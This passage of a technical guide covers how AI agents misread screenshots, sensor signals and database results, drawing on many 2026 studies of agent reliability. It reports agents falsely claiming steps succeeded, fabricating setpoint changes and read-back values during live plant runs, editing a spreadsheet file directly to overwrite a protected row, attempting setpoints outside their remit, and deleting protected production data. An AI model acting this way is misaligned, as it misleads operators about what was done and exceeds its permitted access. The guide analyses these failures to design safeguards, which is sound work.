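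**The model picks the right element but gives the wrong place.** For example, it names the Confirm button, but a cross drawn at the logged coordinates falls beside it. If the crosses are all off in one direction, the scaling is wrong. If they scatter closely around small targets, the picture has probably lost too much detail. A cross squarely on another button suggests that the model chose the wrong element. In that case, a more specific instruction, such as "the blue button at the bottom right", will help more than a sharper picture.

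**Some of the content is hidden.** A list continues below the edge of the window, or a pop-up covers the button. The model describes the screenshot correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. For example, it reports that the supplier has three delivery slots because only three were visible. A hidden obstacle can also make the agent repeat the same click several times with no change between screenshots. A similar pattern appears when the screen changes after the screenshot is taken and the agent clicks where the target used to be.

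**The model can describe the expected result instead of what the screenshot shows.** For example, after clicking Confirm, it may write that the order has gone through when the screenshot shows an error message. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes acts as if a step had succeeded without checking. It suggests instructing Claude to take a screenshot after each step and state in one sentence what it shows. An engineer can compare that sentence with the screenshot, but the sentence may also describe the expected result.

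Several of these errors can occur in one run. Dong and colleagues label a failed run by the earliest error that made it fail, which is usually the one to fix. If the agent misread the tank level and then missed a button while ordering, correcting only the click would still have resulted in the wrong order.

### Describing pictures that are not there

In an extreme form of the fourth error, the model describes a picture it never received. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report released with the model in August 2025, already covered a test with missing images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested the problem on a larger scale. They wrote questions about images in 20 categories of medicine, science, technology and everyday life, and sent them without the images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details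 in over 60% of cases on average. With extra instructions of a kind common in tests of image models, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The invented details included number plates and expiry dates.

An agent could be in this position whenever a screenshot capture fails. Anthropic's sample code, for instance, contains a placeholder image that the developer is supposed to replace with a real screenshot. If nobody does, every screenshot request returns the same meaningless picture with no error. Asadi and colleagues asked each question on its own, whereas an agent usually has earlier screenshots in its context, so their percentages may not apply to agents. But those earlier screenshots could make an invented description more convincing, because the model has seen what the page normally looks like.

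Filters can catch the crude cases. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 samples and found that the models answered without relevant visual evidence between 57.3% and 75.0% of the time. They then used a separate image model to measure how well each picture matched its question, and withheld the answer if the match was poor. The best version reduced the rate to about 6%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) changes the model's training instead. This eliminated answers about blank images, but some errors remained when the picture was of the right kind but not the one in question. The trained model also refused some valid images.

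This remaining case is the dangerous one for an agent. A screenshot of tank 14's page, or an hour-old screenshot of tank 4's page, looks almost exactly like a current screenshot of tank 4's page. A filter that compares the picture with the question probably won't detect either error, and neither will a model that refuses blank images.

It is less clear how much the same habit affects ordinary screenshots. *Mirage Probes* (2026) mentions the hypothesis that the mechanism also operates when an image is present. Asadi and colleagues provide indirect support for this. Across six benchmarks, models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed, though much of that accuracy may only reflect questions that reveal their own answers. An engineer can test a particular agent by replacing the screenshot with a blank or outdated one and checking whether the agent's description changes.

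The harness can also prevent some of these errors. If a capture fails, it should return an explicit error and no picture. It could also print a random four-digit code in the margin of each new screenshot and require the model to repeat it. A model without the picture would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the code, and an old screenshot would have an old code. A correct code shows only that the model read the margin of the right screenshot, so it could still have misread the tank level.

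### The page's structure as a second source

A web page also exists as code, which the browser turns into the document object model, or DOM, a tree of all the page's elements. The browser then derives the accessibility tree from the DOM. This is a smaller tree of roles and names that screen readers use to describe the page to blind people. The agent can be given either one as text. Playwright, a program for automating browsers, gives each element in the accessibility tree a reference, such as e12 for a button named "Submit". When the agent asks for a click on e12, Playwright finds the button, so the agent doesn't have to scale coordinates and the button's size doesn't matter.

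Text from the page also prevents misread digits, because the agent receives 76.6 as characters. It can include list entries that a person would have to scroll to see. But it omits much of what makes a screen understandable. A chart may appear only as an unnamed drawing area, and an icon without a label as an unnamed button. Colour and position are usually missing, so a red number can look like any other. The accessibility tree may also list a button without showing that a pop-up covers it. Dong and colleagues likewise note that the page's code reveals meaning that pixels can hide, and that screenshots preserve visual relationships missing from the accessibility tree.

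An agent should first use the structured description to read values and press named buttons on a well-made web page. It needs the screenshot for drawings, maps, remote desktops and old programs that expose no structure. When an action is hard to undo, the agent should use both. It should identify the button and read the amount from the structured description, and check the screenshot for a warning or pop-up in the way. If the two disagree, the agent should stop and look again. If they agree, that confirms only what the page displays, because both come from the same page.

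Structured access also creates a risk, because an agent can reach data and functions that the visible page would keep from it. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks. In one task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row when it should have added new purchases.

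### From single clicks to whole tasks

The original OSWorld benchmark tests whether agents can complete whole tasks on a real desktop, which takes more than finding the right button. The median task takes a person about two minutes. Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude with computer use completed 14.9% of the tasks. People complete 70% to 75%. Claude Opus 4.8 has since reached 83.5% on a revised version of the benchmark.

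*OSWorld 2.0*, from June 2026, has 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts, bank records, an earlier report and an email that arrives halfway through. The best configuration, Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 20.6% of tasks at a cost of about $72 each, with a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%. The tests did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

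The two scores measure different things, so one agent's partial score is not comparable with another's completion rate. The benchmark checks the final state of the computer against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. The partial score credits each checkpoint the agent satisfies, while completion requires all of them. If an agent satisfies each of 27 checkpoints with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, its partial score will be about 95%, but it will complete only $0.95^{27}$, or about 25%, of its tasks. An agent with a partial score of 50% might complete half of its tasks and satisfy no checkpoints in the rest, or satisfy half of the checkpoints in every task and complete none.

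Opus 4.8's two scores imply that the tasks it did not complete earned about 43% of their points on average. The value of this partial work depends on the job. A half-edited video may save a person some time, but an expense claim with the right receipts and the wrong account code will be sent back. The completion rate is more relevant for an agent that works alone, while the partial score is more useful to a developer checking whether a new version is getting closer to finishing the tasks.

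According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents usually failed because they lost track of requirements, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed where they should have asked, or skipped checks. They seldom failed because they couldn't handle the interface. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. Timing and perception still caused trouble in tasks that people find easy. Only 11.1% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were also easy for the agents.

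Benchmark scores contain errors too. Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 runs that five older benchmarks, including the original OSWorld, had marked as failures, and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the automatic check rejected it, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. One task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The researchers did not look at runs marked as successes, so the audit can't show whether the benchmarks are too strict overall. Among the 122 failures they confirmed, poor planning and missing checks were more common causes than wrong clicks and other errors in carrying out a step.

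## Reading sensors and plant data

An agent that reads plant data through a tool instead of a screen avoids misplaced clicks, but it still depends on the conversions that turn the sensor's signal into text. Most of these are simple arithmetic, and a mistake usually produces a wrong number that still looks plausible.

### From pressure to text

Like the level sensor in tank 4, a pressure transmitter sends its measurement as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes (mA). If its range is 0 to 10 bar, a program at the other end of the wire converts the current $I$ back into a pressure $p$ like this:

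$$p = 10\ \text{bar} \times \frac{I - 4}{16}$$

At 12 mA the fraction is one half, so the pressure is 5 bar. The current doesn't indicate the range, so an engineer enters the 10 in the program's configuration. If they enter 16 by mistake, the program converts the same 12 mA to 8 bar. The result is 60% too high at every pressure except zero, where it is correct. A technician who empties the line and sees the reading fall to 0 finds nothing wrong. To catch the error, they have to compare the reading with a second known pressure, preferably near the top of the range.

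Units cause similar trouble. A pressure of 5 bar equals 500 kilopascals, or about 73 pounds per square inch. If the 5 bar is gauge pressure, measured relative to the surrounding air, the absolute pressure is about 6 bar. An agent that receives only the number 5 or 6 can't tell whether it is gauge or absolute pressure, because both values are plausible for the same line.

The scale starts at 4 mA so that a dead line differs from an empty one. A cut wire carries 0 mA, which a working transmitter never sends. Now suppose the line is failing and the current has dropped to 3.5 mA. The controller should mark the value as bad. If a later program drops that flag and keeps the arithmetic, the agent receives

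$$10 \times \frac{3.5 - 4}{16} \approx -0.3\ \text{bar}$$

This would be a slight vacuum as a gauge pressure, which is physically possible, so a model may well explain it as a pump drawing too hard. Other programs make the fault harder to see. If a program replaces negative pressures with 0, the line looks empty. If it averages ten readings, nine of 5 bar and one of −0.3 bar, it reports about 4.5 bar. The tool should therefore check the current before converting it, and return an explicit failure without a number when the current is outside the valid range. The engineer should take the exact limits from the transmitter's manual, because working instruments can go slightly below 4 mA or above 20 mA.

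### Drift and shared faults

A transmitter's reading can also drift slowly. If it rises by 0.02 bar a month while the pressure stays constant, a true 5 bar will read about 5.5 after two years. Neither a range check nor a check for sudden jumps will catch this. An agent that looks at the history will see what appears to be a slow rise in pressure and may recommend cleaning a filter. Only a comparison with something outside the instrument, such as a reference gauge, shows that the transmitter has drifted.

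Plants often use several instruments for an important measurement. With three transmitters, a program can take the middle value. If they read 5.0, 5.1 and 8.0 bar, the middle value is 5.1 bar, whereas the faulty 8.0 reading would raise the average to about 6.0 bar.

This works as long as no more than one transmitter is wrong. If all three connect to the line through the same small pipe and dirt blocks it, they may keep reading 5.0 bar while the pressure in the line rises to 9. If a technician has copied the wrong range to all three, they will all wrongly read 8 bar. As with the alarm and the float switch on tank 4, agreement is strong evidence only if the instruments can fail independently. Connecting one transmitter separately would help with the blocked pipe. A program can also raise an alarm when a reading stops fluctuating, since pressure in a running plant almost always varies a little.

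Calculated values can share a fault too. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a test plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that supplies very dry air to a chamber. The plant's software assumes an atmospheric pressure of 1013 hectopascals, and four calculated quantities depend on that assumption. Six depend on assumptions about two flow sensors. If an agent compares two quantities that depend on the same wrong assumption, both may be distorted. The researchers list the assumptions behind each calculated value, so an engineer who finds that an assumption is false knows which values to recalculate.

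The plant also has ordinary sensor problems. One dew-point sensor in the chamber reads high, so the operators don't use it for decisions. The relative humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5%, where the plant mostly runs. In one incident, a humidity reading held at 0% triggered a series of shutdowns. Such a reading is hard to recognize as an error in this plant because the usual values are close to 0%. Status flags can also be wrong. One indicated normal operation during an abnormal cycle in the drying unit.

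### What the agent needs besides the number

Joo and Kim tested how much such background information helps. They built nine tasks from the plant's records and gave them to four open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 9 billion and about 750 billion parameters. The models avoided the most plausible wrong conclusion in about 6% of trials when they saw only controller addresses and raw integers, and in 60.5% when they also saw names, units and quality flags. The test added all three at once, so it doesn't show how much the flags alone contributed.

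The researchers then added a text of about 45,000 characters on the sensors' known faults, the links between machines and the lessons of past incidents. This raised the rate to 80.2%, although with only nine tasks the true gain could be from 3 to 38 percentage points. The gain was 45 to 70 points in three tasks whose answers were in the text, while the changes were +13 and −3 points in two tasks whose lessons were not. The models mostly used the plant information in the text and seldom worked out the rest. Still, the 9-billion-parameter model with the text scored higher than the largest model without it.

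The models also needed the information in their context. When they could read the plant's incident journal only through a search tool, they used that tool in 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. They earned full marks for identifying the humidity reading as the trigger of the shutdowns when the lesson about it was in the context, but only a third of the marks when the lesson was only in the searchable journal. An engineer who knows that a sensor reads high should therefore put that fact in the tool's reply, next to the value. These results come from one plant, and another language model graded the answers.

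A model's general knowledge of sensors is unreliable. Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions about which sensor reveals which machine fault. It answered 55% correctly, and 88% after training on similar questions. When the researchers altered the test, for instance by rewording questions and shuffling options, the trained model's score fell to 43%. Larger models may do better, but operators won't phrase questions the way a training set does, so a plant should test its agent with reworded questions.

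### When a person contradicts the sensor

Sometimes a sensor reading is correct and a message in the same context contradicts it. Zhang and colleagues measured which one a model follows. They constructed 252 conflicts in which the sensor data supported the correct one of four answers and a user's statement supported a wrong one. In 144 of the conflicts, the model had to recognise what a person was doing from motion data, given as raw entries such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801". Four models with 4 to 35 billion parameters answered these 144 conflicts, giving 576 results.

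Zhang and colleagues write that the models' answers agreed with the user in 88.8% to 100% of these cases, although the lowest figure in their table is 90.0%. No model's answers agreed with the sensor in more than 1.6% of the cases. The 35-billion-parameter model did no better than the smallest model.

The models followed the user less often when the sensor data came in a form that models can interpret, but they didn't always answer correctly. With smart-home logs that included room names, the three smaller models followed the sensor in 8% to 10% of cases and the largest in 37.5%. With health data that included labels, units and a personal baseline, such as a resting heart rate of 95 against a usual 65, two models followed the sensor in just over half of cases and the user in 15% or fewer. The other two mostly chose an answer that neither source supported.

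These datasets differ in subject as well as format, so the researchers also rewrote the same sensor data in words. One model's accuracy rose from 4.0% to 15.5%, while the other's stayed at 15.1%. When they also tried to reduce the user's influence inside the model, accuracy on the motion tasks rose from at most 1.6% to between 21.9% and 27.5%, about what guessing among four answers would achieve.

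The sensor was right in every case Zhang and colleagues tested, so they say the question was whether the models could use correct sensor data at all. In other cases a transmitter may drift, and a person standing next to the machine may know better, so a model that believes the person over the sensor could be showing sensible caution. Zhang and colleagues argue that general doubts about sensors don't explain their results, because a model with such doubts would distrust readable data as much as raw numbers, and these models did not.

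The reply is convincing on whether the models were being cautious, but it also means that "trust" is a misleading word for what happened. Two of the models scored only between 28.6% and 40.5% on sensor data with no contradicting statement, while guessing gives 25%. They could barely use much of this data, so the user's sentence was often the only evidence they could act on.

The study included no frontier model from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, because its method needs access to a model's internal values. The study's rates may not apply to a newer model that reads "line pressure 5 bar". A plant can test its own agent by giving it a correct reading and a false message. It can also avoid the weakest format by having ordinary software interpret raw signals and pass on the result in words, with a unit. The engineer should decide which source takes priority for each kind of question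 and put that rule in code. Zhang and colleagues don't want sensors to take priority every time, since a person's own report is usually better evidence of pain or tiredness.

### Direct control, supervisory control and advice

The damage from a wrong reading depends on what the model controls. Suppose a line is at 5 bar, as it should be, but the agent's tool is set to the wrong range and reports 8 bar.

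| Arrangement | What the model decides | If the model stops responding | Effect of the false 8 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The position of the valve | Nothing adjusts the valve unless other software takes over | The model closes the valve until the tool shows 5, when the true pressure is 3.1 |
| Supervisory control | The setpoint, a target that an ordinary controller maintains | The controller keeps to the last setpoint | The model asks for a lower setpoint, and fixed limits restrict the change |
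| Advice only | What to recommend to an operator | The operator carries on without it | The operator can compare the 8 in the message with the 5 on the control panel |

The table assumes the wrong range is in the agent's own tool. If it is in the plant's controller, the controller and the panel will also show 8, and none of the arrangements will prevent the error.

When a model controls a process directly, it also has to keep up with it. Some experiments have worked. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) summarises a heating and cooling test in which a language model did about as well as a controller trained by trial and error. Damarla and Zhu cite a water-tank study by Wen and colleagues in which the model did much better at adjusting an ordinary controller than at controlling the tank directly.

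That ordinary controller was a PID controller, the standard type in industry. It calculates the valve position from the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing, each multiplied by a number called a gain. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes two ways for a language model to choose the three gains. The model can propose them once, before the controller starts, or keep revising them while other software measures how the plant responds.

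Older methods may still tune controllers better than language models do. In *Numbers Beat Words* (2026), a classical tuning method reached an error of 0.106 on a single reactor loop, close to the best possible 0.102, while the language model reached 0.162. On a harder system of four connected tanks, a simple use of the model scored worse than no feedback control. A more elaborate version did better than the simple methods, but a decades-old technique that calculates the gains from recorded data beat it. If a plant only needs better gains, the older methods are worth trying first.

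The model's work in supervisory control is harder to reduce to a formula. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), a model proposes targets for a distillation column, a gate checks them, and a conventional controller moves the valves. The experiment compares four set-ups: fixed targets with simple controllers, a more advanced controller, that controller with the model, and that controller with both the model and the gate. Each of the last two adds one part to the set-up before it, so the comparison separates the effect of the model from that of the gate. An engineer can run the same comparison on a simulation of their own plant before adding an agent.

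### How ordinary software and the model divide the work

Vyas and colleagues set out this division in detail for plants that have developed a fault. They call each component an agent, but most of them are ordinary software:

1. Monitoring software compares the sensor data with normal operation and reports a fault.
2. A language model receives the fault and an extract from a database of the plant's equipment, operating states and limits. It chooses the state the plant should move to.
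3. The model turns that choice into commands or new setpoints.
4. A simulation of the plant runs them.
5. Fixed rules check the simulated result, including the operating limits, the recovery time and the interlocks, which block dangerous combinations of actions.
6. If the plan fails, the system sends the reasons back to the model for another attempt. If no plan passes in time, the plant's safety system takes over.

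The researchers tested the system on simulations of a mixing plant and a chemical reactor, with two small OpenAI models. GPT-4.1-mini handled all 50 mixing runs with a fault, and GPT-4o-mini handled 41. On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. In the paper's discussion, the researchers claim 100% success for GPT-4.1-mini in all scenarios, but their reactor results contradict this.

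One of the mixing faults was a faulty sensor. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs with this fault. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only six, because it often sent the liquid through a bypass when the normal route still worked. The rules rejected its bad plans, but retrying fixed only a third of the runs that needed correction.

The monitoring software had already identified the fault, so this doesn't show that a language model can discover a faulty sensor. The simulation also starts from measured values. If the line is at 5 bar and the data show 8, the simulation starts at 8, and a plan that is wrong for the real line can pass every check. The simulation is much better at catching bad plans than bad readings, so the monitoring software has to check the sensors beforehand.

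Speed also limits where the design can be used. Each of the model's decisions took about two to three seconds, and a complete mixing run took about 33 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini. That is fast enough for filling tanks, but Vyas and colleagues rule out the design for processes that need a response within milliseconds.

### Live runs on a climate plant

Joo and Kim went beyond simulation and let agents change setpoints on their dry-air plant. Every command had to pass through a safety layer, a program independent of the model. It checked whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value was within range and whether a person had recently made a change. It also limited the size of each step, the total change and the time between changes. It then wrote the value, read it back and logged the command.

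In eight runs the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber, and in six it had to raise the chamber temperature by 0.6 °C. It succeeded in all eight dew-point runs and four of the six temperature runs. The processes were slow and the changes were small. In one run, the agent raised the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%, saw the dew point approach the top of its target band and lowered the setpoint to 5.5%.

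The agents sent 61 commands to the safety layer, which refused 25. Of those, fifteen were for a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change and one made too large a change in a single step. The test design partly explains the refusals, because the researchers told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could use. Eleven of the refused commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's notes recommend adjusting together with the air temperature, so the refusals aren't evidence that the agents were reckless. They show that an agent with sensible knowledge of a plant will try controls that its engineers never meant it to use.

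The agents' reports were less reliable than their control of the plant. In one temperature run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five setpoint changes. It gave supposed read-back values for four of them. Twice it detected that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to the plant. An operator who relied on those messages would have looked for a fault in working equipment. Agents reported changes they had not made in at least four of the 14 runs.

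The rate of such fabrication varied by model. In runs with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, 24% to 68% of factual claims had no support in what the agent had just read. The figure was 4% to 19% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked the plant in every turn but did only the dew-point task. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded these claims, but a second model's grades followed a very similar pattern from run to run. In two GLM-5.2 runs, the researchers added the current readings to every prompt and asked again when the agent answered without using a tool. In those runs, 31% to 38% of claims were unsupported, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs without these measures. Because about one claim in three was still unsupported, operators should use the safety layer's log as the record of what happened.

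### Government guidance on language models and safety

The most direct official advice on such uses is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) means the systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the document on 3 December 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and government cybersecurity bodies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

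The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently and can produce plausible but false data. They conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". By safety they mean the physical safety of people and property, not cybersecurity.

The document is voluntary and does not ban language models in plants. It describes language models as typically working in business systems, possibly with data exported from the plant, while predictive machine-learning models typically work closer to the equipment. Where AI does control equipment, the agencies want operators to limit active control without a person in the loop and to have failsafe mechanisms that return the process to conventional automation or manual operation. In Joo and Kim's runs, no person approved individual changes,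 which is the kind of use the agencies want plants to limit.

For networks, the agencies also prefer systems in which the plant pushes data out and the AI has no permanent connection back in. This can work for an agent that only gives advice, but a supervisory agent has to send setpoints to the plant, so it needs a narrow and well-guarded route for them.

They also recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as temperature or vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. For the failing transmitter, an operator could look at a mechanical gauge on the line. Such checks matter most when a routine reading becomes the basis of a safety decision. An agent might use a transmitter reading to suggest a slightly lower setpoint that saves energy. A worker might use the same transmitter to decide whether the line is safe to open, but a reading of 0 bar could come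 from an empty line or from a program that has replaced −0.3 with 0. The worker should follow the plant's procedure for confirming that the line is empty, whatever the agent reports.

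## Querying databases and interpreting the rows

Plants and companies usually store their readings in a database, alongside orders, deliveries and payments. To use this data, an agent first turns a question, such as "How much did we order in September?", into a query, usually in SQL, the standard language for databases made of tables. It then interprets the returned rows to form a belief about the business. *TAHOE* (2026) separates syntax errors, which the database rejects, from semantic errors, where the query runs but returns the wrong data. The agent can correct a rejected query because the failure is explicit, whereas a semantic error produces no error message.

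Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, put 96 questions about 8.6 million Chicago crime records to agents built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. In every configuration, about 5% of the questions led to a query that ran without errors but returned a wrong result. One version of the agent tested each query before running it and sent any error message back to the model. The model then repaired all 160 queries that failed the test, but the test couldn't catch the wrong results, because those queries passed it.

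For the second translation, the researchers looked at 849 answers that only required the model to repeat one large number from the database. It copied the number exactly in 47% of them. In one case, the query returned 2,158,897 arrests and the model wrote 2,158,806. The share of exact answers rose from about 20% in the earlier runs to 100% in the later runs (289 answers), although nobody had changed the agent's code. The researchers suspect that the company hosting the model changed something, but they can't confirm it. The 47% is therefore a poor guide to other systems, but the remedy is simple. Ordinary software can insert the number into the answer, or check that every number in the answer occurs in the rows.

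### The total that doubled

Suppose a company has placed three orders of €100 each, and the supplier has sent each one in two shipments. A manager asks for the total value of the orders and the number of shipments. The agent joins the two tables, which means that it matches each order with its shipments:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount), COUNT(s.id)
FROM orders o
JOIN shipments s ON s.order_id = o.id;
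```

A join produces one row for every matching pair, so each order now appears twice:

| Order | Amount | Shipment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | A |
| 1 | 100 | B |
| 2 | 100 | C |
| 2 | 100 | D |
| 3 | 100 | E |
| 3 | 100 | F |

The query returns 600 and 6. The number of shipments is right, but the company ordered goods for €300.

Comparing row counts reveals the error, since the orders table has three rows and the joined table has six. The agent can also compute the total without the join, using `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders`, which returns 300. A new query with the same join would just return 600 again. Using `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)` in the joined query also gives the wrong total. It adds each different amount only once, and since all three orders have the same amount, it returns 100.

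Row counts can also match by accident. If orders of €100, €200 and €300 had three, zero and zero shipments, the join would produce three rows, all for the first order, and a total of €300 instead of €600. The agent should count the distinct order numbers as well as the rows. Experienced people make this mistake too. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found inflated row counts in the reference answers to four questions in a well-known benchmark.

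### Rows that don't mean what they seem to

Column names can mislead. In a database of Californian schools that Jin and colleagues examined, the column "Enrollment (K-12)" includes kindergarten, but the people who wrote the reference answers used it for grades 1 to 12. They had also labelled the column rtype "unuseful", although it separates schools from school districts. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) describes a "total amount" that could be the price before tax, after tax or with shipping. An agent can look at sample rows before it uses a column, but it may have to ask whoever maintains the data what a total like this one includes.

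Null marks a missing value. A sum in SQL skips nulls, so if one of the three €100 orders has no amount yet, the total is €200, with no warning. A filter for orders whose status is not "cancelled" also leaves out every order without a status, because SQL treats a comparison with null as neither true nor false. Filling in missing values can be worse. In the Chicago data, Rao and colleagues replaced missing dates with the most frequent date of the same year and missing crime types with "OTHER OFFENSE", so a query can no longer separate these guesses from recorded facts.

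Queries can miscount records near the start or end of a period. If a customer in Berlin orders at 00:30 on 1 October and the database stores universal time, the row shows 22:30 on 30 September and the order counts towards September. Jin and colleagues found four reference queries that ended a period at the first instant of its last day and so left out almost all of that day. A safer filter for September specifies the time zone and runs from the start of 1 September up to, but not including, the start of 1 October.

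A query can add amounts in different currencies, but the total is meaningless. For example, adding €100 and ¥15,000 gives 15,100. The agent should group amounts by currency before adding them. If the table has no currency column, the agent has to find out which currencies the amounts are in before it uses the total.

Sometimes the agent sees only part of a query result. Rao and colleagues gave the model that wrote the answers only the first ten rows, but correct results had as many as 77. The database should therefore do the counting and adding, and the tool should report the total number of rows along with the ones it shows.

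The rows may also come from the wrong environment, as in the confusion that led to the PocketOS deletion. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides the damage?* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports trials in which small language models worked on twelve database systems. In one of them, Valkey, the production data was in database 0, where every connection starts. With the default setup, agents lost protected data there in 57 trials, 23 of them because of a command meant to empty the test data. A tool can guard against this by labelling every result with the server and database name, taken from the connection rather than from the model's request.

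### Empty results

Before ordering a delivery for tank 4, an agent queries the database for an open order and gets no rows. If there is no open order, the agent may go ahead, but if the query missed one, two lorries will come.

The filter may be wrong. *SafeQL* (2026) gives the example of a search for "leo" that finds nothing because the capitalisation differs, and standard databases raise no error when this happens. The plant's table might list the tank as "TK-04". The agent may also lack permission to see the rows. A database usually returns an error when it refuses access to a whole table, but many can also hide individual rows from a user, and the agent then can't tell a hidden order from one that doesn't exist. Tables can also seem to be missing when an account is restricted. Several of the accounts Kaya and colleagues set up could not list the database's contents, so the researchers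 gave the agents a separate inventory tool with fuller rights.

The agent can narrow down the cause in a few steps:

1. It counts the rows in the table without any filter. A count above zero shows that the table has content and that the agent can read at least some of it.
2. It adds the conditions back one at a time. When the count drops to zero, it lists the values that actually occur in that column. If they include "TK-04" but not "tank 4", the filter was wrong.
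3. It searches for something that must exist, such as last week's completed delivery to tank 4, with the same tank name. If that is missing too, the tank name or the permissions are at fault.
4. It checks for hidden rows. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, setting `row_security` to off makes a query fail with an error where the database would otherwise leave rows out. Elsewhere, a tool with full read access can supply the count.

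If doubt remains, the agent should treat the open order as unknown and not as absent.

Retrying a query does not replace these steps. *MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in MongoDB, which stores documents instead of table rows. Gemini 3.1 Pro put an extra pair of quotation marks around a field name, so its filter tested a field that no document had. MongoDB accepts such a filter and returns nothing. Eight tool calls later, the model still gave an empty answer, although two documents matched the correct filter.

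### How well models turn questions into queries

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question into a database query. One of the main tests, BIRD, has 12,751 pairs of questions and queries on 95 databases. The BIRD paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, reports that the data keeps its original, often untidy format and that many questions come with a hint about what a term means. The scorer runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results. Data engineers and students scored 92.96%.

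Google's Gemini-SQL2 leads with 80.04%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* (June 2026). These are Google's own figures, and the company had not published a paper on the system at the time.

Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 questions on company databases that often contain more than 1,000 columns. On XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard, the best system had reached 90.31% by the end of May 2026. Scores depend heavily on the software around the model. Three agents built on Claude Sonnet 4 scored 25.78%, 38.39% and 61.43%, so a company can't infer its agent's accuracy from the model alone.

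### Errors in the answer keys

Jin and colleagues used an AI reviewer to flag suspicious questions and reference queries, then checked them by hand. They found errors in 263 (52.8%) of 498 questions from Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, and in 76 (62.8%) of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries.

These rates include ambiguous questions, and a faulty reference query can still return the right result. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected a reference query only if this changed the result, and it still corrected 412 entries in BIRD's development set, about 27% of its 1,534 questions. Similarly, when Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample of 100 questions and ran 16 agents again, the verdict changed on about 24 questions for the average agent. Roughly a quarter of BIRD's verdicts therefore seem unreliable, which is larger than the gap between Gemini-SQL2 and its rivals.

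The corrections didn't help every agent. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points could be chance, so the new order isn't reliable either. The human score also measures agreement with the answer key, so errors in the key can distort it too, although nobody has audited BIRD's hidden test questions.

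High scores on Spider 2.0-Snow need similar caution. To pass seven of the audited questions, an agent had to remove quotation marks from its output, an instruction missing from the questions. XLANG Lab has released the expected answers so that developers can test their own systems. A score of 90% may partly reflect familiarity with the test's conventions. However, the lab revised its reference queries after the version that Jin and colleagues audited, and may have fixed some of the errors.

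A company deciding what to buy gets better evidence from a few dozen of its own questions, with verified answers, than from either leaderboard. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) recommends accepting several correct queries for each question, so that the test doesn't reject an answer for including a harmless extra column.

### From reading to writing

BIRD's Mini-Dev contains only queries that read data, but SQL uses the same kind of filter to select rows for a report and rows for deletion. If an agent gets the filter wrong, someone can rerun a report, but deleted rows are gone.

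An agent that can write a database filter may still mispredict which documents the filter will match. Chen and colleagues gave four models small collections of documents with MongoDB filters and asked which documents each filter would select. GPT-5.5 was right in 92.1% of cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 85.1%, DeepSeek's reasoning model in 72.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 70.1%. Three of the models had also written the test items, and they got 10% to 31% of their own items wrong. Every item combined several known pitfalls, so everyday filters should be easier. When Opus 4.8 was wrong, it usually missed documents that did match, so a deletion using that filter would have removed more documents than the model predicted.

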